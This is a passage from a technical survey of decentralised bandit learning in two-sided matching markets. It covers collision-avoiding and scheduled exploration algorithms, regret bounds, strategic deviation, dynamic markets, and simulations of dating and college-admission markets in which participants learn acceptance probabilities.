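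The delay breaks this cycle as soon as one player repeats its proposal while the other moves. With λ = 0.1, this happens with probability 0.18 in each round, so the collisions last between five and six rounds on average. Half the time, the players go directly to the stable matching and stay there, because each player's alternative arm is no longer plausible.

Better information about values would not remove the need for the delay. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also describe a market with three players and three arms in which all participants already know their own preferences. Players p1 and p3 collide on a2, then p2 and p3 on a1, then p1 and p2 on a3, and the sequence repeats. Each loser moves to the arm that the third player has just won and displaces that player, who becomes the next loser.

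### Guarantees and simulations

When all arms rank the players alike, the algorithm works even without the delay. The top player never loses a collision. If it tries a worse arm by mistake, it may displace the second player, which may displace the third a round later. Liu, Ruan and colleagues proved that whenever the player ranked k collides or accepts too poor a match, some player ranked at least as high made such a mistake within the last k rounds. The number of those mistakes grows logarithmically, so regret does too, as log T / Δ² multiplied by the number of arms and the cube of the player's rank.

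With arbitrary rankings the guarantee is far weaker. It covers only pessimal stable regret, and it comes from a bound on the expected number of rounds in which the players' proposals don't form a stable matching:

$$24\,\frac{N^5K^2}{q^{N^4+1}}\,\log T\left(\frac{\log T}{\Delta^2}+3\right), \qquad q=(1-\lambda)\lambda^{N-1}.$$

Here q is the chance that one particular player moves while all the others repeat their proposals. By an older theorem, players can reach a stable matching from any unstable one by resolving at most N⁴ blocking pairs, one at a time and in the right order. The proof relies on the random delays eventually producing that sequence, which has a probability of at least q to the power N⁴.

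With three players and λ = 0.1, q is 0.009 and the exponent is 82, so the constant is about 10^168 before multiplying by N⁵K². If λ is chosen to make q as large as possible, players repeat two thirds of the time and the constant is still about 10^68.

The algorithm does much better in simulations. Liu, Ruan and colleagues ran it for 5,000 rounds on ten random markets of each size, with 5, 10, 15 or 20 players and as many arms. Regret and instability took longer to level off in larger markets, but the slowdown was far from exponential. Making the players' tastes more alike had no visible effect in markets of ten players, although one might expect more collisions when everyone wants the same arms.

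These simulations made learning easy. Consecutive arms differed in value by 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so about 50 samples are enough to separate two arms over 5,000 rounds. The preferences were also random, while the bound has to hold even in the worst possible market. Liu, Ruan and colleagues call the exponential dependence an artefact of their analysis, but they cite earlier work showing that similar random procedures can take exponentially long in some markets, even when preferences are known. The simulations are good evidence about typical markets but provide little evidence about these slow ones.

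### Exploring on a schedule

Players coordinate slowly when they have to wait for the right ones to hesitate at the right moment. Later algorithms instead have the players follow a timetable, which they can set up without a platform if they all start in the same round.

Each player first gets a number. In Sankararaman and colleagues' version, everyone proposes to the first arm in round 1. The player it accepts takes the number 1 and stays there while the others move to the second arm. After N − 1 rounds, every player has a different number, which is also its rank if all arms rank the players alike. The players can then rotate through the arms from different starting points, as they did on the explore-then-commit platform, and sample every arm without colliding.

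*Beyond $\log^2(T)$ Regret for Decentralized Bandits in Matching Markets* (Basu, Sankararaman and Sankararaman, 2021) uses such a rotation to bound optimal regret in general markets. Its algorithm works in phases that double in length. In each phase, the players rotate briefly, run deferred acceptance in the market itself, and keep the resulting matches until the phase ends. Unlike players in conflict-avoiding UCB, they need to see only their own outcomes. Optimal regret grows as K log^(1+ε) T, for any positive ε, plus a term that doesn't depend on T.

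That constant is again enormous. In phase i, the players sample each arm about i^ε times and then commit for up to 2^i rounds. The chance of a wrong ranking has to fall faster than the phases lengthen, and with a small gap this doesn't happen until i is on the order of (1/Δ²)^(1/ε). By then 2^i rounds have passed. With ε = 1 and a gap as large as 0.5, the constant in the theorem is about 10^154. Yet in simulations the algorithm beat conflict-avoiding UCB, which uses more information. Neither bound predicts the algorithms' performance well.

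*Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* (Kong and Li, 2023) removed the exponential term by having players rotate until their confidence intervals separate. Optimal regret is on the order of K log T / Δ², the same as with the explore-then-commit platform. No one has to know Δ, though the players do need to know T.

Kong and Li's algorithm also needs fewer comparisons. When N players propose in order of preference, a player's rivals can occupy at most N − 1 arms, so no player has to go below its Nth choice. Only the gaps among its first N + 1 choices matter. With five players and a hundred arms, a player doesn't need to distinguish its fortieth choice from its forty-first, even if they are nearly tied.

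Zhang, Wang and Fang obtained another polynomial bound on optimal regret in 2022 by having players communicate through deliberate collisions. Wang and Li (2025), in *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, give two versions of that bound, K log T / Δ² in their table and NK log T / Δ² in their text.

### Collisions as messages

A rejected player at least learns that a stronger rival made the same choice, and players who agree on when to collide can use rejections to pass on information.

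UCB-D3, the algorithm by Sankararaman and colleagues, relies on such messages. It applies to *serial dictatorship*, where all arms rank the players identically. In each phase, players first run UCB on their active arms. Then, in a signalling block, every player except the top-ranked one takes a turn proposing to each arm once, while the others keep proposing to the arm they matched with most often in that phase. The arms that reject a player during its turn are the ones higher-ranked players have claimed, so the player drops them for the next phase and keeps the rest.

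With five players and five arms, a signalling block takes 20 rounds. Over 13 phases, the players spend 260 rounds signalling and 8,191 rounds learning. A high-ranked player may claim the wrong arm early on, and the error can spread down the ranking as others drop an arm they should have kept. But the players redo their lists after every phase, so an arm dropped by mistake can return.

This fails when arms have different rankings, because two players may each keep the other from exploring. Basu and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-D4, handles some of these cases by having a player also drop an arm for the current phase if it has collided there more than a set fraction of the time. The fraction has to be small enough to end a deadlock quickly but large enough that a player doesn't drop its own stable match after a few unlucky collisions. Their guarantee for UCB-D4 covers markets with a single stable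 matching that remains stable when any of its matched pairs leave.

Wang and Li reduced the regret from exploration under serial dictatorship. Their players signal about every log T rounds, from the highest rank to the lowest, and a player whose choice hasn't changed sends no message. Each player then learns only about arms that no higher-ranked player has chosen. Regret is on the order of N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ. With five players, a hundred arms and a gap of 0.1, the multiplier on log T is 1,500, compared with 10,000 in Kong and Li's bound, ignoring constants.

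The table compares what these algorithms assume. Its bounds use slightly different definitions of Δ.

| Algorithm | Arm rankings | What a player sees | Coordination | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-avoiding UCB (Liu, Ruan and colleagues) | Any | Every match | Same rule, no phases | log² T / Δ², times a factor exponential in N⁴; pessimal |
| UCB-D3 (Sankararaman and colleagues) | Identical | Its own outcome | Common start, phases and signalling | NK log T / Δ² |
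| UCB-D4 (Basu and colleagues) | Different, with one robust stable matching | Its own outcome | Common start, phases and signalling | NK log T / Δ² |
| Phased explore-then-commit (Basu and colleagues) | Any | Its own outcome | Common start, numbering and rotation | K log^(1+ε) T, plus a constant exponential in a power of 1/Δ²; optimal |
| Explore-then-Gale–Shapley (Kong and Li) | Any | Every match | Common start, numbering, rotation and known T | K log T / Δ²; optimal |
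| Multi-level selection (Wang and Li) | Identical | Every match | Common start, numbering and signalling | N log T / Δ² + K log T / Δ |

The better bounds mostly depend on closer coordination, with players following a shared timetable. Servers running one company's software could easily do this, but employers who join a freelance site on different days could not, and neither could players who each choose their own algorithm.

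### Losses that no algorithm can avoid

Sankararaman and colleagues proved that some of this regret is unavoidable. Under any decentralised algorithm that performs reasonably across all markets, the player ranked j in certain markets with serial dictatorship has regret of at least the order of (j − 1) log T / Δ² or K log T / Δ, whichever is larger. The second term is the usual regret from learning about K arms.

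The first term comes from other players' learning, as p2's loss did in the two-player market where p1 barely preferred a1. Suppose each player has a different favourite arm, and a player ranked above player j values j's favourite only Δ less than its own. The higher-ranked player must sample j's favourite about log T / Δ² times to be sure of its preference, and player j loses its match each time. If all j − 1 players above j are in this position, j loses matches to each of them. This term doesn't apply to the top-ranked player, whose regret under UCB-D3 is on the order of K log T / Δ.

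This is harder to avoid in a matching market because collisions are asymmetric. The winner receives its reward as usual and, if it sees only its own outcomes, can't tell that it displaced anyone. In models where everyone who collides gets nothing, a player notices when it has got in someone's way, and some algorithms achieve regret on the order of log T / Δ per player.

Wang and Li's upper bound depends on N, K, T and Δ in the same way as this lower bound, so under serial dictatorship it can be improved only by a constant factor. For general markets, the best bounds described above still multiply log T / Δ² by K rather than N.

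### Tricking a rival into leaving

All these guarantees assume that players follow the algorithm. Players have little reason to deviate under serial dictatorship. A player can't affect anyone ranked above it, so it can get an arm better than its stable match only when a higher-ranked player makes a mistake. Liu, Ruan and colleagues proved that if only one player deviates from conflict-avoiding UCB under serial dictatorship, it gains at most on the order of log T. Sankararaman and colleagues proved a similar result for UCB-D3.

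With arbitrary rankings, a player can exploit the way its rivals avoid conflict. Liu, Ruan and colleagues show this in a market with these preferences:

| Player | Ranks arms | Arm | Ranks players |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | a1, a3, a2 | a1 | p2, p1, p3 |
| p2 | a2, a1, a3 | a2 | p3, p2, p1 |
| p3 | a1, a3, a2 | a3 | p3, p1, p2 |

The only stable matching gives each player the arm with its own number. Player p3 would prefer a1, but a1 ranks it last. So p3 repeats a three-round manoeuvre while p1 and p2 follow the algorithm. Once they have learned their preferences, and when no random delay interferes, it goes like this:

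| Round | p3 proposes to | p2 proposes to | p1 proposes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a2, accepted | a2, rejected | a1, accepted |
| 2 | a3, accepted | a1, accepted | a1, rejected |
| 3 | a1, accepted | a2, accepted | a2, rejected |

In round 1, p3 takes an arm it doesn't want to push p2 away. Player p2 goes to a1 instead and displaces p1. In round 3, p1 avoids a1 because p2 won it last time, but p2 has already gone back to a2, so nobody competes with p3 for a1.

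Suppose a1 is worth 1 to p3, a3 is worth 0.4 and a2 is worth 0.1. With the manoeuvre, p3 earns 1.5 every three rounds, compared with 1.2 from staying with a3. p1 gets its stable match in one round out of three and nothing in the other two.

Random delays sometimes make the plan fail, but Liu, Ruan and colleagues proved that for any λ between 0 and 1/4, there are values for which p3's gain grows in proportion to T. On the platform that ranked by UCB, by contrast, a lone player could do better than its best stable match only about log T times. They left open whether any decentralised algorithm can combine low regret with a similar guarantee in general markets.

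### When players come and go

The algorithms so far assume a fixed market. Ghosh, Sankararaman and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Competing Bandits in Non-Stationary Matching Markets*, let preferences drift smoothly over time but kept a fixed set of players and identical arm rankings. Arrivals and departures pose a different problem because they can suddenly change the stable matching and disrupt any shared timetable.

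In *Decentralized Bandits without Global Clock for Dynamic Matching Market*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first consider players who arrive at different times and never leave. Each player cycles through the arms from a random starting point, using only its own clock. If an arm rejects it, the player keeps proposing there for up to K rounds, by which time a rival that is only exploring should have moved on. If the rejections continue, the player concludes that a rival the arm prefers has settled there and rules the arm out as a long-term match. This is safe because newcomers never improve another player's best stable match. Regret is on the order of K² log T / Δ².

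When players can leave, it is unsafe for the others to rule out an arm permanently. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026) illustrate the problem in *Decentralized Dynamic Stable Matching* with the same two-player preferences that produced the endless collisions. Suppose p1 has settled with a1 and p2 with a2, and then p1 leaves without notice. Player p2 could now have a1, which it prefers, but a2 still accepts its proposals, so p2 sees no sign that anything has changed. It can find out only by proposing to a1, which wastes a round if p1 is still there.

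In Gao and colleagues' algorithm, settled players occasionally try a more attractive arm at random, with a probability that slowly falls. The arms also learn their own preferences. With K arms, regret over T rounds grows as T^(1−1/K), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is only slightly slower than T in a large market. For 15 arms and 200,000 rounds, T^(14/15) is about 89,000 before any other factors. Still, in simulations with 15 arms, two algorithms designed for fixed markets did worse than this one. They settled faster at first but got stuck in poor matchings after players arrived and left.

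Chen and colleagues found a much more efficient schedule for checking. When players know their preferences, they run deferred acceptance, keep the result for a while and then run it again, keeping each result more than twice as long as the one before. With ten arms, the players recompute the matching at most ten times in a million rounds once the market has settled. They have no shared clock, so they synchronise by colliding at one arm reserved for this purpose.

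Chen and colleagues count *mismatched* rounds, in which at least one player is away from its best stable match. If the last arrival or departure happens in round t\*, their protocol has on the order of t\* + K² log T mismatched rounds. They also prove that any protocol that recovers in time proportional to t\* must have at least on the order of t\* + log T mismatched rounds in the worst case. Players could check for departures less often, but they would then take longer to notice one. If the recovery time may grow as the square of t\*, for example, the number of mismatched rounds due to checking falls from the order of log T to log log T.

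When both sides must learn their preferences too, the number of mismatched rounds rises to the order of t\* + K⁴ log T / Δ². No algorithm can improve the dependence on T and Δ, even in a fixed market, so departures no longer change how this number grows with T. The factor K⁴ is still large (10,000 for ten arms), and every participant has to run the same protocol.

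## Learning who will accept from acceptances and rejections

In most of the algorithms above, players don't have to guess who will accept them, because they know which rivals each arm prefers, see who won each arm, or follow a timetable that keeps them from competing for the same arm. Without such help, a player has to estimate a counterparty's willingness to accept from the acceptances and rejections it has received.

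### Value times the chance of a yes

In the dating market of Das and Kamenica, each woman asks out one man per round. She has an estimate Qⱼ of the value of a date with man j and an estimate pⱼ of the probability that he will accept. To do as well as she can in the current round, she asks out the man with the highest pⱼQⱼ.

Values never change in this model, so Qⱼ is a plain average over her dates with man j. Acceptance does change, so her estimate of it has to forget old answers. After each offer to man j, she updates

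$$p_j \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,p_j + \eta\, I,$$

where I is 1 if he accepted and 0 if he refused. Das and Kamenica set η to 0.05, so each answer moves the estimate a twentieth of the way toward 1 or 0.

She updates pⱼ only when she asks man j, so a low estimate is hard to correct. Suppose a man worth 8 always accepts her. She will ask a man worth 9 only if she thinks he will accept with probability above 8/9. If she starts out certain that he will accept, three refusals in a row are enough to stop her asking. Once her estimate is close to zero, he would have to accept 43 offers in a row to bring it back above 8/9, and she has no reason to make those offers under this rule.

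### What a rejection leaves open

An agent may refuse a proposal because it would never accept the proposer, or only because it currently has a better partner. The second reason can disappear at any time, because it depends on what the proposer's rivals are doing, and they are learning too.

Dai and Jordan (2020), in *Learning Strategies in Decentralized Matching Markets under Uncertain Preferences*, give a formula for the case of two colleges competing for a student. Let μ be the chance that the student prefers college 1, and s the chance that college 2 also makes an offer. College 1's acceptance probability is then

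$$\pi = 1 - s + \mu s.$$

If college 1 finds that 60% of such students accept, μ might be 0.2 and s 0.5, or μ might be 0.5 and s 0.8. As long as conditions stay the same, college 1 can't tell these cases apart, however many acceptances and rejections it sees. The difference matters once college 2 changes its behaviour. If college 2 starts making offers to everyone, college 1's acceptance rate falls to 20% in the first case and to 50% in the second.

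An agent can use yes-or-no answers to learn how often a counterparty accepts under present conditions and to detect that this rate has changed, but it can't use them to work out the counterparty's ranking or predict what will happen when a rival arrives, leaves or changes its mind.

Players can learn part of an arm's ranking from the names of the players who win conflicts over it. Liu, Ruan and colleagues point out that players in their model don't need to know the arms' rankings at the start. Each player can assume that every arm ranks it first. Whenever it loses a conflict, it learns that the arm prefers the winner, and this stays true because the rankings are fixed. Learning the rankings this way adds at most N²K lost conflicts across the market, or 125 with five players and five arms.

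When matches last, a proposer may be competing with the receiver's current partner, whom the proposer can't see. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marriage market in which a language model judges value and a separate learner predicts acceptance. In this market, the standard a proposer must meet changes with the receiver's current partner.

### Five women and five men

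Das and Kamenica tested how much this matters in a market of five women and five men. The five people on each side are worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 to everyone on the other side, and being single is worth 0. The only stable matching therefore pairs the best woman with the best man, the second-best with the second-best, and so on. The reward from a date varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. Participants start with random guesses of values, between 6 and 10, and of acceptance probabilities, between 0 and 1.

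The study compared three procedures. Under *deferred acceptance*, everyone submits a ranking each round and a platform computes the matching, with women proposing. Under *simultaneous offers*, each woman asks one man, and each man sees all his offers before choosing. Under *sequential offers*, offers arrive in random order and a man must answer each one before he sees the next. He therefore has to estimate how likely each woman is to ask him, and he accepts when the current offer is worth more than he expects from waiting.

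Participants usually make the choice that looks best, but in round t they choose at random among the alternatives with probability ε^(t/1000). Das and Kamenica call ε the initial exploration rate, though under this formula it is the rate in round 1,000. Each participant explores in about 430 of the 30,000 rounds when ε is 0.1, and in about 9,100 when ε is 0.9. The table gives the share of 500 runs that settled on the stable matching.

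| ε | Deferred acceptance | Simultaneous offers | Sequential offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 31.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 78.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 99.8% | 22.4% |

Under sequential offers with ε at 0.1, women ended up an average of 0.97 places away from their stable partners in the ranking, compared with 1.6 if people had paired up at random.

Deferred acceptance works so well because a woman loses nothing by ranking an unlikely man first. If he refuses, the refusal happens inside the platform's calculation and she still gets a date that round, so she has to learn only the men's values. When Das and Kamenica quadrupled the standard deviation of the rewards, with ε at 0.4, the share of stable outcomes under simultaneous offers fell only from 65.8% to 60.0%, so learning values was evidently not the hard part. They attribute the failures mainly to the structure of the problem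 and the shifting acceptance probabilities.

One of their runs shows how this goes wrong:

1. The second-best man starts out with the best woman. He refuses all the other women, who learn that asking him is a waste of a round.
2. The best woman discovers that she can get the best man, and leaves.
3. This sets off a chain in which every other man moves up to a woman one place better than his last.
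4. The second-best man would now accept any of the women who used to ask him, but they have stopped asking. He ends up with the worst woman.

The whole shift happens between about rounds 1,600 and 1,900, and the result lasts until the end of the run. The second-, third- and fourth-best women have all given up on a man who is worth more than any of their current partners and who would prefer any of them to his current partner. That makes three blocking pairs, none of which forms.

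The second-best woman is in the position described earlier, with a reliable man worth 8 and a very low opinion of a man worth 9. Only random exploration would make her ask him again. With ε at 0.1, she has on average five or six exploratory rounds left after round 1,900, spread over four men, compared with more than 7,000 when ε is 0.9. The second-best man can't correct her mistake because men don't make offers. Das and Kamenica note that this can't happen to a woman, because she can always make an offer.

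### Who gained and who lost

Das and Kamenica also measured each participant's regret per round, relative to the stable matching, over the last 10,000 rounds. Negative regret means the participant did better than it would have with its stable match.

| Rank | Women, simultaneous (ε = 0.1) | Men, simultaneous (ε = 0.1) | Women, sequential (ε = 0.9) | Men, sequential (ε = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
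| Best | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.578 | 0.552 |
| Second | 0.090 | 0.278 | −0.023 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.236 | 0.136 | −0.153 | −0.148 |
| Fourth | 0.238 | −0.126 | −0.005 | −0.024 |
| Worst | −0.690 | −0.414 | −0.171 | −0.187 |

Under simultaneous offers, the worst woman gained at the expense of all the other women, and the two worst men gained at the expense of the top three. The second-best man lost more than anyone else, which is consistent with the run above. Under sequential offers, the best woman and the best man bore nearly all the loss.

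The first two columns each add up to zero. Everyone agrees on what each person is worth, so any matching that leaves nobody single gives the women the same total reward, and the same is true for the men. In these columns, instability only moved reward from one person to another. Under sequential offers, the women together lost 0.23 per round and the men 0.20, so some people must have gone without a date. Exploration probably explains part of this loss. With ε at 0.9, it still accounted for 12% of choices in round 20,000 and 4% at the end.

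This market is hard because all five women want the same man. The participants also follow a simple rule that ignores how others learn. Das and Kamenica tried two other exploration rules and found no improvement, but they couldn't compute what fully rational participants would do. The exact percentages probably wouldn't hold in other markets. The way the second-best man lost his suitors seems more general, because it requires only that proposers stop asking people who have refused them.

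### Optimism about acceptance

If people give up on each other too soon, one remedy is to make them overestimate their chances at first. Das and Kamenica tried this under sequential offers by replacing p in every decision with

$$p' = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,p,$$

where α falls steadily from 1 at the start of the run to 0 at the end. Participants still update p as before. At first everyone acts as if acceptance were certain and tries for the best person available. As α falls, they give up on those who keep refusing and settle for someone nearer their own rank.

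A woman who is sure that a man worth 8 will accept her will now keep asking a man worth 9 as long as 9α is greater than 8, even if her own estimate of his willingness is zero, so she keeps testing whether his refusals are permanent. In a run of 30,000 rounds, she would do this for about the first 3,300, which is longer than the whole sequence that left the second-best man with the worst woman.

Stable outcomes became more likely at every level of exploration that Das and Kamenica tried, but participants gave up reward while they held out. In the extreme case, the worst woman would ask the best man for 12,000 rounds and go without a date each time he refused, even if she had no chance with him and the worst man was sure to accept her.

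With optimistic participants, increasing exploration by raising ε from 0.1 to 0.6 made stability less likely. Stability became more likely again only when ε rose above 0.6. Das and Kamenica explain this by saying that a little exploration is enough to learn the values, and that any more makes acceptance estimates less reliable just as people are settling down, because some of the answers come from participants who are choosing at random.

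### Making several offers at once

Multiplying value by acceptance probability makes sense when a proposer has one offer to make and a refusal wastes it. Dai and Jordan study proposers that can make many offers at once, such as colleges. In their model, a student's value to a college is a public score v, such as a test result, plus a private measure of fit e. The college has q places and pays a penalty γ, larger than any student's value, for each student it expects to enrol beyond that. If student j accepts with probability πⱼ, the college's expected payoff from a set of offers is

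$$\sum_{j}(v_j+e_j)\,\pi_j \;-\; \gamma\,\max\Big\{\sum_j \pi_j - q,\;0\Big\}.$$

Dai and Jordan proved that a simple cutoff is close to optimal. The college ranks students by value alone and makes offers down the list until its expected enrolment reaches q. Acceptance probabilities affect only how far down it goes. This works because the college has a limited number of places but can make as many offers as it likes. On average, a student who accepts 10% of the time brings in a tenth of her value and takes up a tenth of a place, so her value per place is the same as if she were certain to come.

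Suppose one student is worth 1 to a college and accepts 20% of the time, while another is worth 0.6 and accepts 80% of the time. If the college can make only one offer, it should choose the second student, for an expected value of 0.48. If it has one place but can make two offers, making offers to both students yields one acceptance on average and an expected value of 0.68.

The college also has to predict how popular it will be this year. Dai and Jordan have it fit a statistical model to past offers and answers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to accept. It then chooses the popularity level to plan for by weighing the harm of empty places against the penalty for too many students. In their simulations, planning for average popularity did much worse as that penalty rose. They recount that Princeton had to put up mobile homes in 1995 when too many students accepted. In admissions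 data for 37 American colleges from 2015 to 2017, they found that the share of admitted students who enrolled had changed significantly at 13.

If colleges instead rank students by value times probability of acceptance, the resulting matching can be unstable. Consider three students and three colleges with one place each. College 1 values student 2 at 3 and student 3 at 2.5. Over 2,000 practice rounds, student 2 accepted its offers about two thirds of the time and student 3 always did, so the products are 1.99 and 2.5, and college 1 makes its offer to student 3. College 3 passes over its favourite for the same reason. The colleges' total payoff is 7.5, and college 1 and student 2 form a blocking pair, since student 2 is matched with the college she likes least. With the cutoff rule, colleges 1 and 3 make offers to their favourites, who accept, and the matching is stable with a total payoff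 of 8.

College 1's record of the practice rounds was accurate, but its estimate was misleading because much of that record reflected college 3's experimentation. The only college student 2 prefers to college 1 is college 3, which ranks her last of the three students. In the practice rounds, colleges made random numbers of offers, so college 3 sometimes reached the bottom of its list and made her an offer. Once college 3 has a single place to fill, it has no reason to do so, and she would accept college 1 every time.

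As the data accumulate, Dai and Jordan's method produces a matching that is stable in a weaker sense than usual. They don't count a student and a college as a blocking pair if the expected penalty for over-enrolment made the student a bad risk when the college chose its offers. A college may therefore finish with an empty place while a student who would have taken it goes unmatched. Colleges also collect this data slowly, because they observe only one level of popularity each admissions season.

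### When a refusal comes too late

Many markets have more than one stage of offers. A proposer that is refused can try again, but by then its next choices may have accepted someone else. Dai and Jordan (2021), in *Learning in Multi-Stage Decentralized Matching Markets*, show that proposers in such markets should favour counterparties whose acceptance is predictable. In every stage but the last, a college replaces a student's acceptance probability π with π − ηδ. Here δ is half the difference between her acceptance probabilities when the college is most and least popular, and η is the weight the college gives to this uncertainty.

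Suppose two students each accept with probability 0.5 in an average year. The first student's probability is always 0.5, while the second's ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so her δ is 0.3. If η is 0.5, her adjusted probability is 0.35. The college then counts her at 70% of her value per expected place, so she ranks below the first student even if the first student is worth only three quarters as much.

This is the reverse of UCB, which adds a margin for uncertainty. A UCB learner can later use what it learns about an option. Here the college has less chance to do so, because the student leaves the market once she accepts an offer and popularity will be different next year. Dai and Jordan's method is still optimistic in one case. If a student's score lies outside the range the college has tried before, the method treats her as certain to accept, so that the college tests its assumptions about students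 it has never approached.

Avoiding unpredictable students raises the colleges' expected payoff but hurts some students. A student may get no offer from a college she prefers, even though that college made one to somebody it likes less. Dai and Jordan proved that this becomes more likely the less predictable her acceptance is, and more common across the market as η rises. Employers do the same when they decline to interview a strong candidate because they assume the candidate will turn them down, so they never make the offer that could have shown they were wrong.

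### Learning from a blocking pair

In all these models, proposers learn from the answers to their own offers. A learner may also infer preferences from pairs who would leave their assigned partners for each other. *The Complexity of Interactively Learning a Stable Matching by Trial and Error* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Gonczarowski and Kempe, 2020) considers a market whose participants know their own preferences, but whose matchmaker knows none of them and can only propose complete matchings. After each proposal, the matchmaker learns either that the matching is stable or the identity of one blocking pair. If there are several, an adversary chooses which one to reveal.

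A blocking pair is more informative than a rejection, because it gives one definite comparison in each member's ranking.

As noted earlier, resolving randomly chosen blocking pairs one at a time can take exponentially long. An adversary can keep the process going forever. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues describe a better approach:

1. Guess a full ranking for every participant, consistent with everything learned so far.
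2. Propose a matching that is stable under the guessed rankings.
3. If a blocking pair appears, at least one of the guessed comparisons must be wrong. Record the correct ones and guess again.

With n participants on each side, there are n²(n − 1) comparisons to get right, so this takes on the order of n³ proposals at most. Careful guessing reduces this bound to the order of n² log n. The matchmaker picks each ranking so that any comparison it gets wrong was also wrong in at least a fifth of the rankings still possible for that participant. Every blocking pair then eliminates at least a fifth of some participant's possible rankings. The two bounds are about equal with 20 participants on each side, at roughly 7,600 proposals, so careful guessing has the lower bound only in larger markets. With 100 on each side, it needs at most about 326,000 proposals, compared with 990,000 for the simple method.

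No method can do much better, because an adversary can force on the order of n² proposals even if one side's rankings are known and identical and the other side's are random. The adversary reveals only blocking pairs that involve the top-ranked man until the matchmaker has found his partner, then does the same for the second man, and so on. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues learned only after presenting their paper that Bei and colleagues had proved the n² log n bound and a similar lower bound in 2013.

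The task is harder when participants can have several partners. If a firm and a worker block a matching, the matchmaker learns that the firm prefers this worker to one of its current workers, but not which one. About n³ log n proposals are still enough, though nobody has shown how to compute them efficiently when firms are large.

### Learning only from one's own matches

The matchmaker sees the whole market and loses nothing when a proposal fails. In *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, Shah, Ferguson and Marden (2024) study what participants can achieve if they see only their own proposals, answers and rewards, and neither side knows its preferences at the start. They assume rewards have no noise, so participants learn the value of a match the first time they make it.

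In their method, a proposer normally repeats its usual proposal, but with a small probability ε it proposes to a random counterparty instead. If the result is better than usual, it asks the same counterparty again in the next round and switches only if it gets the same reward. If its usual partner refuses, it also asks once more before giving up, because a rival's one-time experiment may have caused the first refusal.

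One experiment by a member of a blocking pair is enough to move the market out of an unstable matching. Disrupting a stable matching takes either two experiments at nearly the same time or a proposer sitting out a round, which the rule allows with probability ε². If ε is 0.01, the single experiment has a probability on the order of 1 in 100, while a disruption of a stable matching has a probability on the order of 1 in 10,000. So when ε is small, a market that has run for long enough spends almost all its time in stable matchings. Shah and colleagues don't say how long that takes, and a smaller ε also means longer waits between useful experiments.

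More feedback could make this easier. Etesami and Srikant (2024), in *Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings*, show that a slightly richer signal, which they call waiting-list feedback, can turn the problem into a *monotone game* once they add a smoothing term to the payoffs. Many simple learning rules are known to reach equilibrium in such games without coordination.

Receivers can also manipulate proposers that learn this way. If receivers know the proposers' rule, they can ignore better offers most of the time, but less often the better the offer is. Shah and colleagues proved that the market then settles on the receivers' best stable matching, which is the proposers' worst. In the earlier two-player market where a player's stable match was worth either 1 or 0.5, both players would get 0.5.

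## When both sides are learning, and what interviews save

Most of the models so far assume that arms know whom they prefer. Shah and colleagues dropped that assumption, but their rewards had no noise, so an arm learned a player's value to it from a single match. With noisy rewards, an arm can be wrong about its own preferences for a long time, and its mistakes also hurt the players who propose to it.

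### An arm that accepts the wrong player

Suppose p1 and p2 both propose to a1, whose expected reward is 0.5 higher with p1 than with p2. If a1 has matched ten times with each and rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that its observed average reward from p2 will be higher is 13%. In that case a1 accepts p2, and p1 loses the round because of an error in a1's estimates.

When arms are still learning, p1 can also infer less from the rejection. Losing to p2 once shows only that a1's estimates currently favour p2, whereas if a1 knew its rankings, it would prove that a1 always prefers p2. Rejecting p1 also leaves a1 with no new data about p1, because a1 gets rewards only from the player it accepts. A lone learner could get that data by trying the neglected option again, but an arm can choose only among the players who propose to it.

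Even an arm that discovers its mistake may be unable to fix it. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the same two-player preferences that produced the endless collisions. Both players prefer a1, a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2, so the only stable matching pairs p1 with a1 and p2 with a2. Suppose a1 overrates p2 and accepts it, and p1 settles for a2. When a1 later learns that it prefers p1, it can't propose, and p1 has no reason to ask again. The second-best man in Das and Kamenica's dating market was stuck in a similar way.

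Mirfakhar and colleagues fix this by letting a1 turn p2 away and stay vacant for a round. If the players can see which arms are vacant, p2 moves to a2, which prefers p2 to p1, and p1 goes back to a1.

### Two-sided learning without a platform

Pokharel and Das (2023), in *Converging to Stability in Two-Sided Bandits*, adapted conflict-avoiding UCB to arms that are still learning. In the original algorithm, a player avoids an arm that has just accepted a rival it prefers. Here the player can't be sure whom the arm will choose, so it keeps a record of its conflicts with each rival over each arm. After w wins in n conflicts, its estimated chance of winning the next one is

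$$\frac{w}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{3\log t}{2n}},$$

capped at 1. In each round, the player multiplies this estimate, for the rival who won the arm last time, by its upper confidence bound for the arm's value. It proposes to the arm with the highest product, except when a random delay makes it repeat its last proposal. Each arm accepts the proposer it currently rates highest.

A player using this rule gives up much more slowly than one using Das and Kamenica's. In the earlier example of the men worth 8 and 9, three refusals could be enough, but a player using Pokharel and Das's estimate in round 1,000 would need 14 straight losses to the same rival. Since the margin grows with log t, the player will eventually try again.

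Players and arms converged to stable matchings in simulated markets of 5 to 20 players and as many arms, with 1,000 runs for each setting. They took longer than when the arms knew their preferences, and longer still when players had similar tastes. Pokharel and Das suggest that unsure arms let more players stay optimistic about the same popular choices. The slowdown disappeared when participants used Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each option from the learner's current beliefs and picks the highest. Consecutive options differed in value by a full standard deviation of the noise, which made learning easier in these markets. Pokharel and Das proved convergence only for arms that know their own preferences but keep them private.

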